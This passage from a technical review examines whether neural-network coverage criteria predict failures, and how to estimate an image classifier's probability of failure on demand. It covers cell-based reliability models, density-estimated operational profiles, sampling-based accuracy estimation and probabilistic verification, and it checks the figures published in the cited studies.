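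However, adding images of any kind can raise coverage. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) measured 58.5% multisection coverage of a ResNet-20 network using 5,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding 5,000 attack images raised coverage to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.5%.

Chen and colleagues therefore compared test sets of equal size. For each of nine networks, they built 500 sets of 1,000 inputs, each with a random mixture of ordinary and attack inputs, and calculated the rank correlation between a set's coverage and its share of attack inputs. A correlation of 1 would mean that sets with more attack inputs always had higher coverage, and −1 that they always had lower coverage. The table gives the results for an attack called C&W, which searches for small changes to an input that alter the network's label.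 Likelihood-based surprise coverage, in the last column, measures how improbable the network's internal activity on a test input is, given its activity on the training data.

| Network and images | Neuron coverage | Multisection | Strong activation | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | −0.18 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
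| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 0.06 | −0.24 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −0.26 | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.01 |

Across all networks and attacks, the correlation for multisection coverage was at least 0.4 in 1 of 29 cases and negative in 13. Strong neuron activation coverage, which counts units whose activation rises above its training range, did best among the criteria based on individual units, but its correlation reached 0.4 in only five cases.

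Sign-sign coverage, the criterion adapted from aviation software, takes so long to compute that Chen and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on it. They built 200 test sets of 1,000 images for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, using the C&W attack. Sets with more attack images tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.54). The experiment used only one network and one attack, but its result doesn't support the idea that stricter structural criteria track failures better.

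Surprise coverage did much better, with correlations above 0.4 on five of the nine networks. But it depends on an upper limit that the tester sets to exclude irrelevant inputs. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to leave out the most surprising tenth of the values, the correlation fell from 0.91 to −0.21 for LeNet-5 and from 0.68 to −0.86 for ResNet-20. They found no guidance on how to choose the limit, so a developer choosing one for a new network could end up with a negative correlation.

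In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers and retrained each one separately with images from three attacks, for a total of 100 networks. They ran the same ordinary test images through all networks trained on the same dataset. Networks with higher neuron coverage tended to have slightly lower CLEVER robustness scores (correlations between −0.16 and −0.29). These scores estimate how much an image must change before the network labels it differently. Because the study compared networks using the same tests, it doesn't show whether one set of tests is better than another.

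Dong, Liu and colleagues made a second comparison that is closer to how developers would use coverage. They checked whether the attack images that raised coverage most also led to the largest robustness gains after retraining, and found no positive correlation for any coverage criterion.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, found that the kind of test matters more than the coverage it achieves. Retraining on images that a coverage-guided search had altered, for example by blurring, protected networks against similar alterations but not against attacks that follow the network's gradients. Retraining on gradient attacks protected them against those attacks but not against alterations such as blurring.

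### What happens when developers push coverage up

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, deliberately raised neuron coverage. They modified two standard attacks by adding a term that rewards more even activity across a layer's units, which makes inactive units respond. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks, including two that steer a car.

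They then calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the attack's success rate, one for each combination of network, attack and threshold. Only two were strong and positive, both for the same network and attack, and 33 were negative. In 44 of the 64 combinations, higher coverage also correlated with less natural images. The average success rate was 65% without the extra term, 53% with the term at its lowest weight and 35% at its highest.

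This happens because an attack can change each image only slightly, so changes that activate more units leave less room for changes that fool the network. The experiment shows that raising neuron coverage is a poor way to improve an attack that already works well, but not whether coverage can help developers choose among ordinary images. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against making it the sole objective.

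### Attack images as a measure of failures

Most of these studies count successful attacks as the failures that tests should find. But a reliability claim is about the inputs a vehicle will meet in use, and few of those will have been altered to fool its classifier. A test set with many attack images may also leave out most ordinary conditions. Kim and colleagues make this objection in their review of coverage research. They point out that a test set of edge cases can find many failures and still have low coverage, just as one test that exposes a bug in a program runs less of the code than a full set of passing tests.

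The negative correlations are therefore weaker evidence against coverage than they first appear, but coverage does not predict mistakes on ordinary inputs much better. When Chen and colleagues used only ordinary inputs, 45 of 61 correlations between coverage and the share of mistakes were not statistically significant, and none reached 0.4. However, this test was very unlikely to find a strong correlation. Their LeNet-5 network classifies 98.7% of digits correctly, so a set of 1,000 random digits contains about 13 mistakes, and that number typically varies by only about four between sets. Chance explains most of that variation, which leaves little for coverage to predict.

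*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) describes a better measure than the number of mistakes, which can mislead because many mistakes have the same cause. The researchers grouped misclassified images by visual features, true label and wrong label, and counted each group as one fault. For a ResNet20 network on CIFAR-10, about 3,600 mistakes on training and test images formed 177 groups. To check that the groups corresponded to causes, they retrained the network on 85% of the images in one group at a time. On average across the ten largest groups, the retrained networks correctly classified 69% of the group's remaining images but only 30% of the images in other groups.

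The researchers then drew 60 random test sets of each size, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared coverage with the number of faults found. On one CIFAR-10 network, only 3 of 35 correlations were significant, and chance would produce about two. On LeNet-5, four of seven criteria had correlations of about 0.3 at 1,000 images, but on LeNet-1, a smaller classifier of the same digits, no criterion had a significant correlation at that size. A measure of how varied the images are, which ignores the activity of the network under test, had correlations of 0.25 to 0.39 at every size on four networks. These correlations are also weak, but much more consistent. Developers choosing ordinary test images would probably do better to look for variety in the images than in the activity of the units.

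### Where coverage helps

Some criteria do help testers find ordinary mistakes. *Can Coverage Criteria Guide Failure Discovery for Image Classifiers?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied 11 criteria on nine networks and six image collections, using natural images. Two measures of surprise and the two criteria that count outputs beyond the training range could help testers find mistakes sooner by ranking the images, and all four could also pick out images unlike the training data. Chen and colleagues likewise got their best results from surprise and from unusually high outputs.

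All four measures compare a test with the training data. A network is more likely to be wrong about an unfamiliar image, so it makes sense to label those images first, which requires a score for each image. A coverage percentage for the whole set discards most of that information, because it records only the share of surprise levels that at least one test reached. Chen and colleagues found that attack images on VGG-16 had higher surprise values than ordinary ones but fell into so few levels that coverage barely reflected them.

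Coverage-guided tools also find failures that developers can use to retrain a network. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven criteria and three ways of choosing seeds on four image collections, for 84 combinations. The tool altered correctly classified images with effects such as fog, rain and blur. Retraining the networks on the resulting failures raised their accuracy by an average of 77.5 percentage points on altered images held back from training.

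The choice of criterion made little difference to this gain but greatly affected the running time. The fastest criterion, which compares a test's internal representation with the centre of each class, took about two hours on average, while multisection coverage took more than two days. If seven different definitions of coverage lead to similar gains, the alterations may account for most of the improvement. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) similarly attributed the success of earlier tools to the search for adversarial inputs, not to high coverage. In one comparison by Pei and colleagues, removing the coverage term even increased the number of disagreements found. To credit a criterion with finding failures, developers would need to run the same alterations for the same time without the criterion.

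### A score that can fall as tests are added

Kim and colleagues argue that Neural Coverage (NLC), by using the spread of the units' outputs instead of thresholds, loses the properties that make a coverage figure usable. Take a unit that outputs +10 on one test and −10 on another. The variance is 100. If the developers add two tests with outputs of +5 and −5, the variance falls to

$$\frac{10^2 + 10^2 + 5^2 + 5^2}{4} = 62.5$$

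although the larger set includes everything the smaller one did. Developers who wanted a higher score could delete the two new tests.

Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by updating the score only when a test raises it. The final score then depends on the order of the tests. If the outputs of +10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100 and the other two tests don't change it. If +5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5. Kim and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling standard test sets 20 times. For a VGG16 network on ImageNet, the lowest score was 10.42% below the highest. For three networks on CIFAR-10, the difference was between 0.84% and 4.22%.

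The NLC score also has no maximum, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop testing or to state what share of a goal they have reached. NLC adds up scores from every layer, but the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every network that Kim and colleagues examined. If developers cited the total in a safety case as evidence about the whole network, they would mostly be describing the last layer.

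Criteria with thresholds or sections don't have the first two problems. Once a test reaches a section, that section stays covered, whatever order the tests run in. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could still guide a test generator, which needs only a direction to search in. They suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which better reflects how units vary together, but concede that this would not remove the dependence on order or provide a maximum.

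### Why coverage works differently in aircraft software

MC/DC, the aviation rule behind sign-sign coverage, is used for a narrower purpose than its neural-network versions. Engineers first write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised and investigate the parts they missed.

Suppose an aircraft is required to sound a warning if it is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The tests pass, but the coverage report shows that a third condition in the code, a mute switch, never affected the result. There are only a few possible reasons. The engineers may have forgotten a test, the requirements may omit the switch, or the code may be left over from an earlier design or belong to a feature that this aircraft doesn't use. Each reason calls for a definite action, such as adding a test, correcting the requirements or deleting the code.

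An inactive unit in a network rarely leads to such an answer. Yan and colleagues point out that running a new program statement usually exercises a separate piece of functionality, while the meaning of a network's activity may lie in the pattern across all its units. No requirement states what an individual unit should do. If the submarine's developers find that unit 212 has never been active, they can search for an image that activates it, but they won't learn from the result whether a requirement is missing.

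MC/DC is one of the development objectives for aircraft software that Rushby interpreted as evidence of possible perfection, which engineers seldom claim for a neural network. It does not provide a failure rate either. Even for ordinary programs, Chen and colleagues cite a study of Java software that found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and the ability of tests to find faults when the number of tests was held constant. Holding that number constant is debatable, since developers normally raise coverage by adding tests.

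Coverage of the input domain is closer to aviation practice, because developers can trace a gap in the tests to a requirement on the data. If no test shows a half-hidden road sign in light rain, for example, they can collect the missing images. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that testing gives more assurance when developers combine measures of a network's internal activity with measures that don't depend on its structure. The measures that don't depend on structure would come first in a safety case, as requirements-based tests do in aviation.

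### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

Tests chosen for coverage, like AMLAS verification data that concentrates on difficult conditions, are good for finding failures but not for estimating the pfd. Developers want each failure they find to have a different cause, so if fog causes nine mistakes in ten, a few foggy examples are enough for them. An assessor needs more, because repeated failures from the same cause also count towards the pfd.

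Random testing finds rare failures slowly. At a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001, developers would have to label 10,000 images, on average, for each mistake they found. A guided search can be thousands of times faster. In Sekhon and Fleming's experiment, 483 of the 550 generated images (88%) made the networks disagree, but that percentage doesn't estimate how often any of those classifiers fails on ordinary digits.

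This bias can be large. The submarine's classifier mislabels 1 in 10,000 clear images and 1 in 100 murky ones, so its pfd is about 0.0002 off the coast, where 1% of images are murky. Suppose murky images trigger more new behaviours, so a coverage-guided tool produces 900 murky tests and 100 clear ones. If the tests fail at the usual rates, about 9 of the 1,000 will fail, giving an apparent rate of 0.009, which is 45 times the true pfd.

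The bias can also make the estimate too low. In the estuary, the pfd is about 0.005. If a tool soon stops finding new behaviours in murky images and generates 900 clear tests and 100 murky ones, only about 1 in 1,000 will fail. The developers would then underestimate the pfd by a factor of nearly five.

Reweighting can correct such a bias if the developers know how the tests were chosen. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the tool selects input $x$, and $Op(x)$ the probability that $x$ arrives in use. With $n$ independent tests, the estimate is

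$$\widehat{\text{pfd}} \;=\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{test } i \text{ fails}] \times \frac{Op(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

A failure counts for less if the tool over-represents that kind of input. In the coastal example, a murky failure has a weight of 0.01 / 0.9, or about 0.011, and a clear one has a weight of 0.99 / 0.1, or 9.9. With these weights, nine murky failures and an average of 0.01 clear failures give the correct estimate of about 0.0002.

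This calculation assumes that the tool picks murky images at random from those the submarine will meet, but a coverage-guided tool doesn't. It builds each test from earlier ones, keeps those that produce new behaviours and may calculate the next image from the network's gradients, so $q(x)$ is unknown. Many altered images also have no known probability of occurring in use. If the tool can never select some kind of input that the network gets wrong, $q(x)$ is zero for those inputs and no weight can account for the failures they would cause.

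Reweighting also can't replace missing data. A test set chosen to find failures usually has most of its tests in conditions that are rare in operation, where an assessor needs them least. The coastal set has only 100 clear images. If none of them fails, the developers can be 95% confident only that the error rate on clear images is below about 3%. Since 99% of images off the coast are clear, the resulting bound on the pfd is also about 3%, roughly 150 times the true value.

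Fixing the failures that a search finds doesn't reduce the pfd by a known amount either. In the experiments by Vekariya and colleagues, accuracy on the original test images fell by an average of 0.37 percentage points after retraining. The retrained network would probably be much more reliable in a vehicle that often drives in fog, but it would be slightly less reliable in one that encounters only conditions like those in the original images. Developers need to test the network on a fresh sample from the operational profile to find out whether retraining made it more reliable.

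### Claims that a coverage result can support

A coverage result can support a claim about the tests themselves, such as "These 5,000 images reached 91% of the ten-section targets for version 3 of the classifier." The developers have to report the criterion's settings and the training data that defined the ranges. The claim should support a goal about the thoroughness of testing. An assessor should reject any step of the argument that uses it as direct support for a bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd).

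Input-domain coverage can support a stronger claim, such as "The tests include every pair of weather and lighting conditions listed for the site." A regulator can understand this claim and check it against the images. A gap in coverage is also evidence, because an error rate measured without night-time images gives no direct information about performance at night. Adding those images lets the developers check whether the network works at night, but doesn't by itself show that it does.

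A single confirmed failure refutes a claim that the network is always right in some condition. If a search finds no failures, the developers can report how many images they tried, which alterations they used and how large those alterations were. That result is more informative if the same tool, with the same effort, found failures in an earlier version of the network or in a copy with deliberately planted faults. Those earlier failures show that the search can find failures of that kind, but not how rare the remaining ones are.

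A label audit can raise an assessor's prior confidence in a network, but high coverage gives little reason to raise it. Two images could cover every unit of LeNet-1 no matter how many digits the network mislabelled. Even if full neuron coverage were 1.1 times as common among networks that meet the target as among those that don't, it would raise an initial confidence of 50% only to about 52%.

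## Estimating failure probability from local tests and expected use

Tests of a small region of inputs become evidence about the failure probability (pfd) once someone weights them by how often such inputs occur. Dong and colleagues built a reliability model for classifiers on this idea. The assessor divides the input space into small regions called cells, estimates how often an input falls in each cell, estimates the network's error rate within each cell, and adds up the products:

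$$\text{pfd} \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i \,\lambda_i$$

where $Op_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the network mislabels a random input from that cell. Here is the calculation for an input space with only three cells:

| Cell | Share of inputs | Error rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
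| C | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0100 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0132 |

The plain average of the three error rates is 0.0703, more than five times the pfd, because it treats all three cells as equally common. Even with its small weight, cell C accounts for three quarters of the pfd.

The weights and the error rates come from different kinds of data, so the assessor can update them separately. If the submarine moves from the coast to the estuary, for example, the assessor can keep the error rates for clear and murky images and replace only the weights, without labelling any new images.

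### Choosing the size of the cells

To measure an error rate, the assessor needs the correct label of every test point. The model gives each cell a single correct label, so a cell must be too small to contain inputs from two classes. Dong and colleagues rely on a 2020 finding by Yang and colleagues that, in the image collections they studied, images with different labels were always at least $2r$ apart, where $r$ was three to seven times the change that robustness studies usually allow. Distance here means the largest difference in any single input value.

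Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in a unit square, and each point has one of two labels, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart. The researchers therefore chose cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, none of which contains known points with different labels.

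That measured gap can only shrink as more points are added. Dong and colleagues suggest monitoring the gap during operation and redrawing the cells if it changes much. If a cell contains both labels, they cautiously assume that the network is always wrong there. The approach does not handle images whose correct label is uncertain, such as a murky shape that is a pipe nine times in ten, so it leaves out the Bayes error.

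### Estimating the operational profile

Counting the recorded points in each cell would not work, because most of the 62,500 cells contain none. Kernel density estimation instead places a smooth hill on every recorded point and adds the hills together. For inputs $X_1, \dots, X_n$ that each consist of one number, the estimated density at $x$ is

$$\widehat{Op}(x) \;=\; \frac{1}{nh} \sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_j}{h}\right)$$

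where $K$ is the shape of the hill, often a normal curve, and $h$ is its width. The weight of a cell is the density at its centre times its area. In the square, each cell has an area of 0.000016, so a density of 3 gives a weight of 0.000048.

If the hills are too narrow, the profile consists of spikes around past inputs, and if they are too wide, it loses real differences between common and rare conditions. Dong and colleagues chose a width of 0.2 because it gave the best predictions of points held back from the estimate. Hills that wide extend past the edges of the square. For evenly spread points, about 29% of the probability would fall outside, so the assessor has to rescale the weights to add up to 1.

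Density estimation needs no labels, so developers can use records from earlier products or simulations and adjust them with expert knowledge of the new site. They shouldn't just reuse the training data, because it is often balanced between classes. The profile may also change after deployment. Dong and colleagues propose updating the estimate as new images arrive and adding a detector for sudden changes. Bensalem and colleagues also recommend estimating reliability from recorded operating data where verification before deployment is insufficient.

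### Estimating the error rate within a cell

For the points in the square, the assessor draws random points from a cell, runs the network on them, and calculates the share with the wrong label. This estimates probabilistic robustness, the probability that a random input from a region keeps the right label. A verifier determines whether a region contains any counterexample, whereas sampling estimates how much of the region the network gets wrong. If a verifier has proved that the network labels every point in a cell correctly, the cell's error rate is zero.

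Measuring an error rate of one in a million would take millions of random points, so for images Dong and colleagues use multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues adapted to neural networks in 2019. The program starts with random images from the region and keeps the tenth that come closest to being mislabelled. It then generates new images at least as close to an error as those, keeps the closest tenth, and repeats this until the images are mislabelled. If that takes six rounds, the error rate is about $0.1^6$, or one in a million, and at a thousand images per round the estimate needs only 6,000 images.

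The results can differ greatly from those of a search for counterexamples. The estimated error rate around one handwritten digit was about $6 \times 10^{-19}$ for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, yet a verifier could not prove the same region safe. The estimated rate around one CIFAR-10 photograph was 0.42 for changes of up to 0.1, so random noise alone would often make that network misclassify the image.

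### Carrying the uncertainty through to the total

Both ingredients are estimates, so Dong and colleagues calculate a variance for the total:

$$\text{variance} \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( (\lambda_i\, s_i)^2 + (Op_i\, t_i)^2 + (s_i\, t_i)^2 \Big)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ and $Op_i$ are the estimated error rate and weight of cell $i$, $s_i$ is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the weight, and $t_i$ is that of the error rate. They then treat the total as normally distributed, so the upper bound with 97.5% confidence is the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations.

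In the three-cell example, suppose the assessor tests 1,000 random points per cell, and the standard deviations of the three weights are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. The variance is then 0.0000056 and the standard deviation 0.0024, which gives a bound of about 0.018. Roughly 70% of the variance comes from uncertainty about how common cell C is, which better records of use would reduce but more tests of the network would barely affect.

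### Changes for images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values, so an assessor can't test every cell when the inputs are images. One compromise is to test only the most common cells and assume that the network always fails in the rest. If the tested cells cover 99% of the profile, the estimated failure probability can't fall below 0.01.

Dong and colleagues chose a different compromise for their image experiments. A variational autoencoder, the kind of network that Byun and Rayadurgam used to measure test coverage, compresses each image to a few numbers. They used 8 numbers for MNIST digits and underwater images, and 16 for CIFAR-10. Density estimation on these numbers gives each image a weight $w_i$. The decoder then turns the numbers back into a cleaned-up image, and the region to be tested consists of small pixel changes around it. Since there are still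 too many regions, the assessor picks $k$ of them at random and calculates a weighted average:

$$\widehat{\text{pfd}} \;=\; \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

At the reported speeds, 70,000 digit regions take about 8 hours and 25,000 CIFAR-10 regions about two days.

### The seven assumptions

Dong and colleagues state their assumptions openly and expect a safety case to justify each one.

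| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Correct labels are stable within some distance, which the data reveal | More data shrink the distance, or some labels are uncertain |
| The data represent the operational profile | Developers balanced the classes, or conditions changed |
| Every input in a cell has the same correct label | The cell is larger than the true gap between classes |
| In every cell, the network does better than random labelling | The network is consistently wrong in part of the input space |
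| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Fog or camera movement changes many pixels together |
| The estimates of weights and error rates are independent | Neighbouring cells take their weights from the same data |
| For images, uncertainty comes mainly from which regions the assessor samples | Individual weights or error rates are badly wrong |

The assumption that the network does better than random labelling probably matters most, because the assessor needs it to label empty cells. These cells have no recorded point to supply the correct label, so Dong and colleagues use the label the network gives to most random points in the cell. With two labels, doing better than random guessing means being right more than half the time, so the majority label is correct. The assumption isn't sufficient with ten labels, because a network that is right 40% of the time in a cell and gives the same wrong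 label otherwise still does better than random guessing, but its majority label is wrong.

### The published estimates

Dong and colleagues also made two artificial sets of points, one sparse and one dense. The table compares their estimates with ordinary test errors.

| Points in the square | Test error | Plain average over cells | Estimated pfd | Published 97.5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 | 0.004899 |
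| Sparse set | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 | 0.008319 |
| Dense set | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 | 0.005252 |

In the Siemens challenge, weighting by the profile raises the estimate from 0.003 to 0.005 because inputs are most common near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes. Weighting changes little for the sparse set because its profile is nearly flat.

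For images, they compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered to cause errors.

| Network | Test error | Estimated pfd |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.0235 | 0.000474 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | 0.000177 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

The simulated underwater vehicle in the case study uses a detector for six objects, including a pipe and a docking cage. Video frames are not independent, so Dong and colleagues counted as an input only the frame in which an object first became large enough to recognise. They also left out images that showed more than one object. Adversarial training lowered the estimated pfd but also lowered the detector's mean average precision on test images from 0.92 to 0.85. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when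 the detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The score for the docking cage fell further, from 0.91 to 0.71, which matters because the vehicle has to dock.

Dong and colleagues also tested a real ground vehicle that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training cut the mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and to 0.52 for one-way signs in the test images. They conclude that adversarial training can harm reliability if it reduces accuracy too much. In both case studies, the estimate covers only the label. Assessing whether the detector locates the object correctly, reports it in time and keeps track of it would require separate measures.

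### Why the estimates fall below the test error

Dong and colleagues do not report the following checks, which use only their published method and figures. If the test points come from the operational profile, the test error and the model estimate the same probability. Yet for the sparse set, the test error is nearly ten times the model's estimate. That gap is too large to be chance, because a network with a true error rate of 0.0083 would make eight or more mistakes on 100 test points only about twice in a million tries.

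Dong and colleagues note that these networks are much more robust than image classifiers, so the average error within cells is low. But low error within cells should also mean low test error. The weights can't be the main cause either, because the profile of the sparse set is nearly flat.

The labelling of empty cells is a more likely cause. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the square, and the true boundary between red and green is the vertical line at 0.50, but the network puts it at 0.52. The network then mislabels the whole strip between the two lines, which contains 2% of inputs and 1,250 cells. If the assessor has 1,000 labelled points, about 20 of them fall in the strip, so the mistake is detected in at most 20 cells. In the other 1,230, the network gives every point the same wrong label, which the method treats as correct, so it records an error rate of zero. The estimate is 20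 / 62,500, or about 0.0003, while the true pfd is 0.02. Counting the mistakes on the same 1,000 points would give about 20 / 1,000, or 0.02.

The method can also overestimate the failure probability. If the network's decision boundary passes through an empty cell, some random points get one label and some get the other, and the method counts the minority as errors even if the boundary is in the right place. In empty cells, the method therefore measures how consistent the network's labels are over short distances, and it can't detect a network that is consistently wrong.

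The published figures fit this explanation. The test error is 9.7 times the estimate for the sparse set, 3.7 times for the Siemens challenge and only 1.5 times for the dense set, where more cells are likely to contain data. The labelled points may also underrepresent the network's mistakes. In the Siemens challenge, they are the points the network was trained on, and it mislabels only 0.05% of them.

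Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is strong if some regions have very high error rates, and suggest paying people to label inputs there. Nobody knows in advance where those regions are, so the assessor would do better to have people label a random sample of empty cells, chosen in proportion to their weights. The share of wrong majority labels in that sample would show how much error the model misses.

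In a healthcare case study, Dong and colleagues applied their model to CORONET, a decision tree with 11 inputs that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. Their estimate was about the same as one from 100,000 random samples. If both methods took their labels from the same nearby patients, the comparison tests the sampling but not whether the labels are correct.

### Checking the confidence bounds

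The published bounds don't follow from the published variances. For the Siemens challenge, Dong and colleagues list a variance of 0.000004. Its square root is 0.002, so their formula gives a bound of 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.002, or about 0.0088, rather than the published 0.004899. For the other two sets, the formula gives 0.0156 and 0.0080.

The column labelled as variance probably contains standard deviations, since all three published bounds then match to within rounding. If so, the Siemens estimate is uncertain by less than 0.2% of its value, although it differs from the test error by a factor of almost four. Even the larger recalculated bounds are below the test error for the Siemens challenge and the sparse set.

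The independence assumption also makes the bounds too narrow. Each hill in the density estimate is about 50 cells wide, so neighbouring cells get their weights from nearly the same data. If one weight is too high, the weights around it usually are too. If the errors of all 2,500 weights in a block of 50 by 50 cells rise and fall together, and the cells are equally important, the standard deviation of their combined contribution is 50 times what the formula gives. Resampling the original data and repeating the whole calculation for each sample would capture this dependence. It would not help with the wrong labels, because the same mistake would occur in every repetition.

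### Problems specific to images

The estimate for the ordinary MNIST network is about 50 times lower than its test error. One reason may be that the weighted average counts the profile twice. The assessor picks regions at random from recorded images. If those images represent the profile, common kinds of image already appear more often in the sample, and multiplying by $w_i$ favours them again. In the three-cell example, this gives

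$$\frac{0.70^2 \times 0.001 + 0.25^2 \times 0.01 + 0.05^2 \times 0.2}{0.70^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.05^2} \;\approx\; 0.0029$$

instead of 0.0132. With representative images, a plain average over the sample would be correct. The weights would be right if the assessor picked cells evenly from the whole input space. If the developers balanced the classes, the weights don't help either, because the density estimate describes the same balanced data.

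The uncertainty is also hard to judge when the weights are very uneven, as they were for MNIST. If 100 of the 70,000 sampled images carried nearly all the weight, the estimate would be about as uncertain as one from 100 images, but the variance formula for images would still divide by 69,999.

For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimated pfd is far above the test error, probably because the tests change every colour value by a random amount of up to 0.1, or 25 levels out of 255. Few cameras produce images that grainy. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to such changes, which would explain why it reduced the estimated pfd from 0.32 to 0.10 while the test error nearly doubled. An assessor who chose the network with the lower estimated pfd would pick the one that makes more mistakes on ordinary photographs.

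The results also depend heavily on details of the method. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applied an earlier version of the model to networks with almost exactly the same test errors. It divided the compressed images into cells, tested the most common ones, and estimated failure probabilities of 0.0365 for MNIST and 0.234 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST estimate, about 1 failure in 27 images, is 77 times the later one, about 1 in 2,100. A safety case can't rest on either estimate without an independent check.

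### Newer work on probabilistic robustness

Recent methods can replace sampling within a region with a proof about the probability itself. *BaB-prob* (2025) starts from a correctly classified input, adds normally distributed noise, and determines whether the network still gives the correct label by the required margin with at least a given probability. It splits the problem by the modes of individual units, as branch-and-bound verifiers do. On two toy networks, it and one of three earlier verifiers were correct in every case, while the other two failed to prove some true properties. Calculating the probabilities exactly can take a long time when the noise has many dimensions.

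*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates a guaranteed range for the probability that a network satisfies a safety condition under a given input distribution. The program samples points to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, uses regression trees to divide the space along it, and refines the most probable undecided parts first. Such a range would directly bound the pfd for a small controller with a known input distribution and a written requirement, but image classifiers usually have neither.

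All these results depend on the assumed distribution. For example, the two-unit network with output $y = |x|$ violates the requirement $y \ge 0.1$ on 10% of inputs if they are evenly spread, but on 26% if $x$ follows a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for cases where the distribution of the changes is unknown. Any such estimate has to restrict the possible distributions. Otherwise the worst one puts all its probability on a single counterexample, and the estimate shows only whether a counterexample exists, as ordinary verification does.

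### Labelling a sample of real inputs

The obvious alternative to a model is to draw images at random from actual use and have people label them. The share that the network gets wrong is an unbiased estimate of the pfd, meaning that it is right on average. This method needs no cells, density estimate or assumption about noise. Its main drawback is the labelling effort. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) points out that when a network is very accurate, people spend nearly all their time labelling images that it got right.

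Developers can make better use of the labels by choosing images that the network is likely to get wrong, then reweighting the results to correct for that choice. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) introduced DeepEST, a method of this kind that moves towards probable mistakes as it samples. The same reweighting fails for coverage-guided tools, but it works here because the program sets the selection probabilities, so developers know what they are.

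Stratified sampling divides the images into groups, such as high and low confidence, and labels a random sample from each. The estimate is the sum of each group's share times its measured error rate, as in the cell model, except that people supply the labels. Suppose the groups have the shares and error rates of the three cells above, and the developers can label 1,000 images. Plain random sampling gives a standard error of 0.0036. Dividing the labels among the groups in the best way, about 330, 370 and 300, reduces it to 0.0021. Plain random sampling would need 2,900 labels to match that. Nobody knows the error rates beforehand, so the developers have to guess the best division from signals such as the network's confidence.

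*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods on nine image classifiers and two steering networks. On the digit classifiers, labelling 200 randomly chosen images revealed about 15 mistakes on average. Stratified sampling revealed about 38, and DeepEST, which uses confidence to guide its choice of images, revealed about 80. Most methods estimated accuracy about equally well, but DeepEST and a two-stage method did worse. Plain random sampling was the most stable as the number of labels grew.

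Confident mistakes explain much of the instability. Suppose a program picks images in proportion to the network's doubt, which averages 10%. An image with a doubt of 0.1% has a hundredth of the average chance of selection, so a mistake on it counts as 100 mistakes. In a sample of 200, that mistake raises the estimated pfd by 0.5.

Some methods transfer to other tasks better than others. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) tried 13 sampling strategies on 17 language models that classify computer code, for example as vulnerable or safe. Several strategies estimated accuracy no better than random sampling, but two kinds of stratified sampling did better on all three tasks. With 200 labels and the best signal for each task, their typical errors were 0.019, 0.021 and 0.028, compared with 0.025, 0.034 and 0.034 for random sampling. Random sampling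 would need between 1.5 and 2.6 times as many labels to match them. One strategy's typical error on vulnerability detection was 0.16 to 0.33, depending on the signal, which is too large for it to be useful for estimating accuracy.

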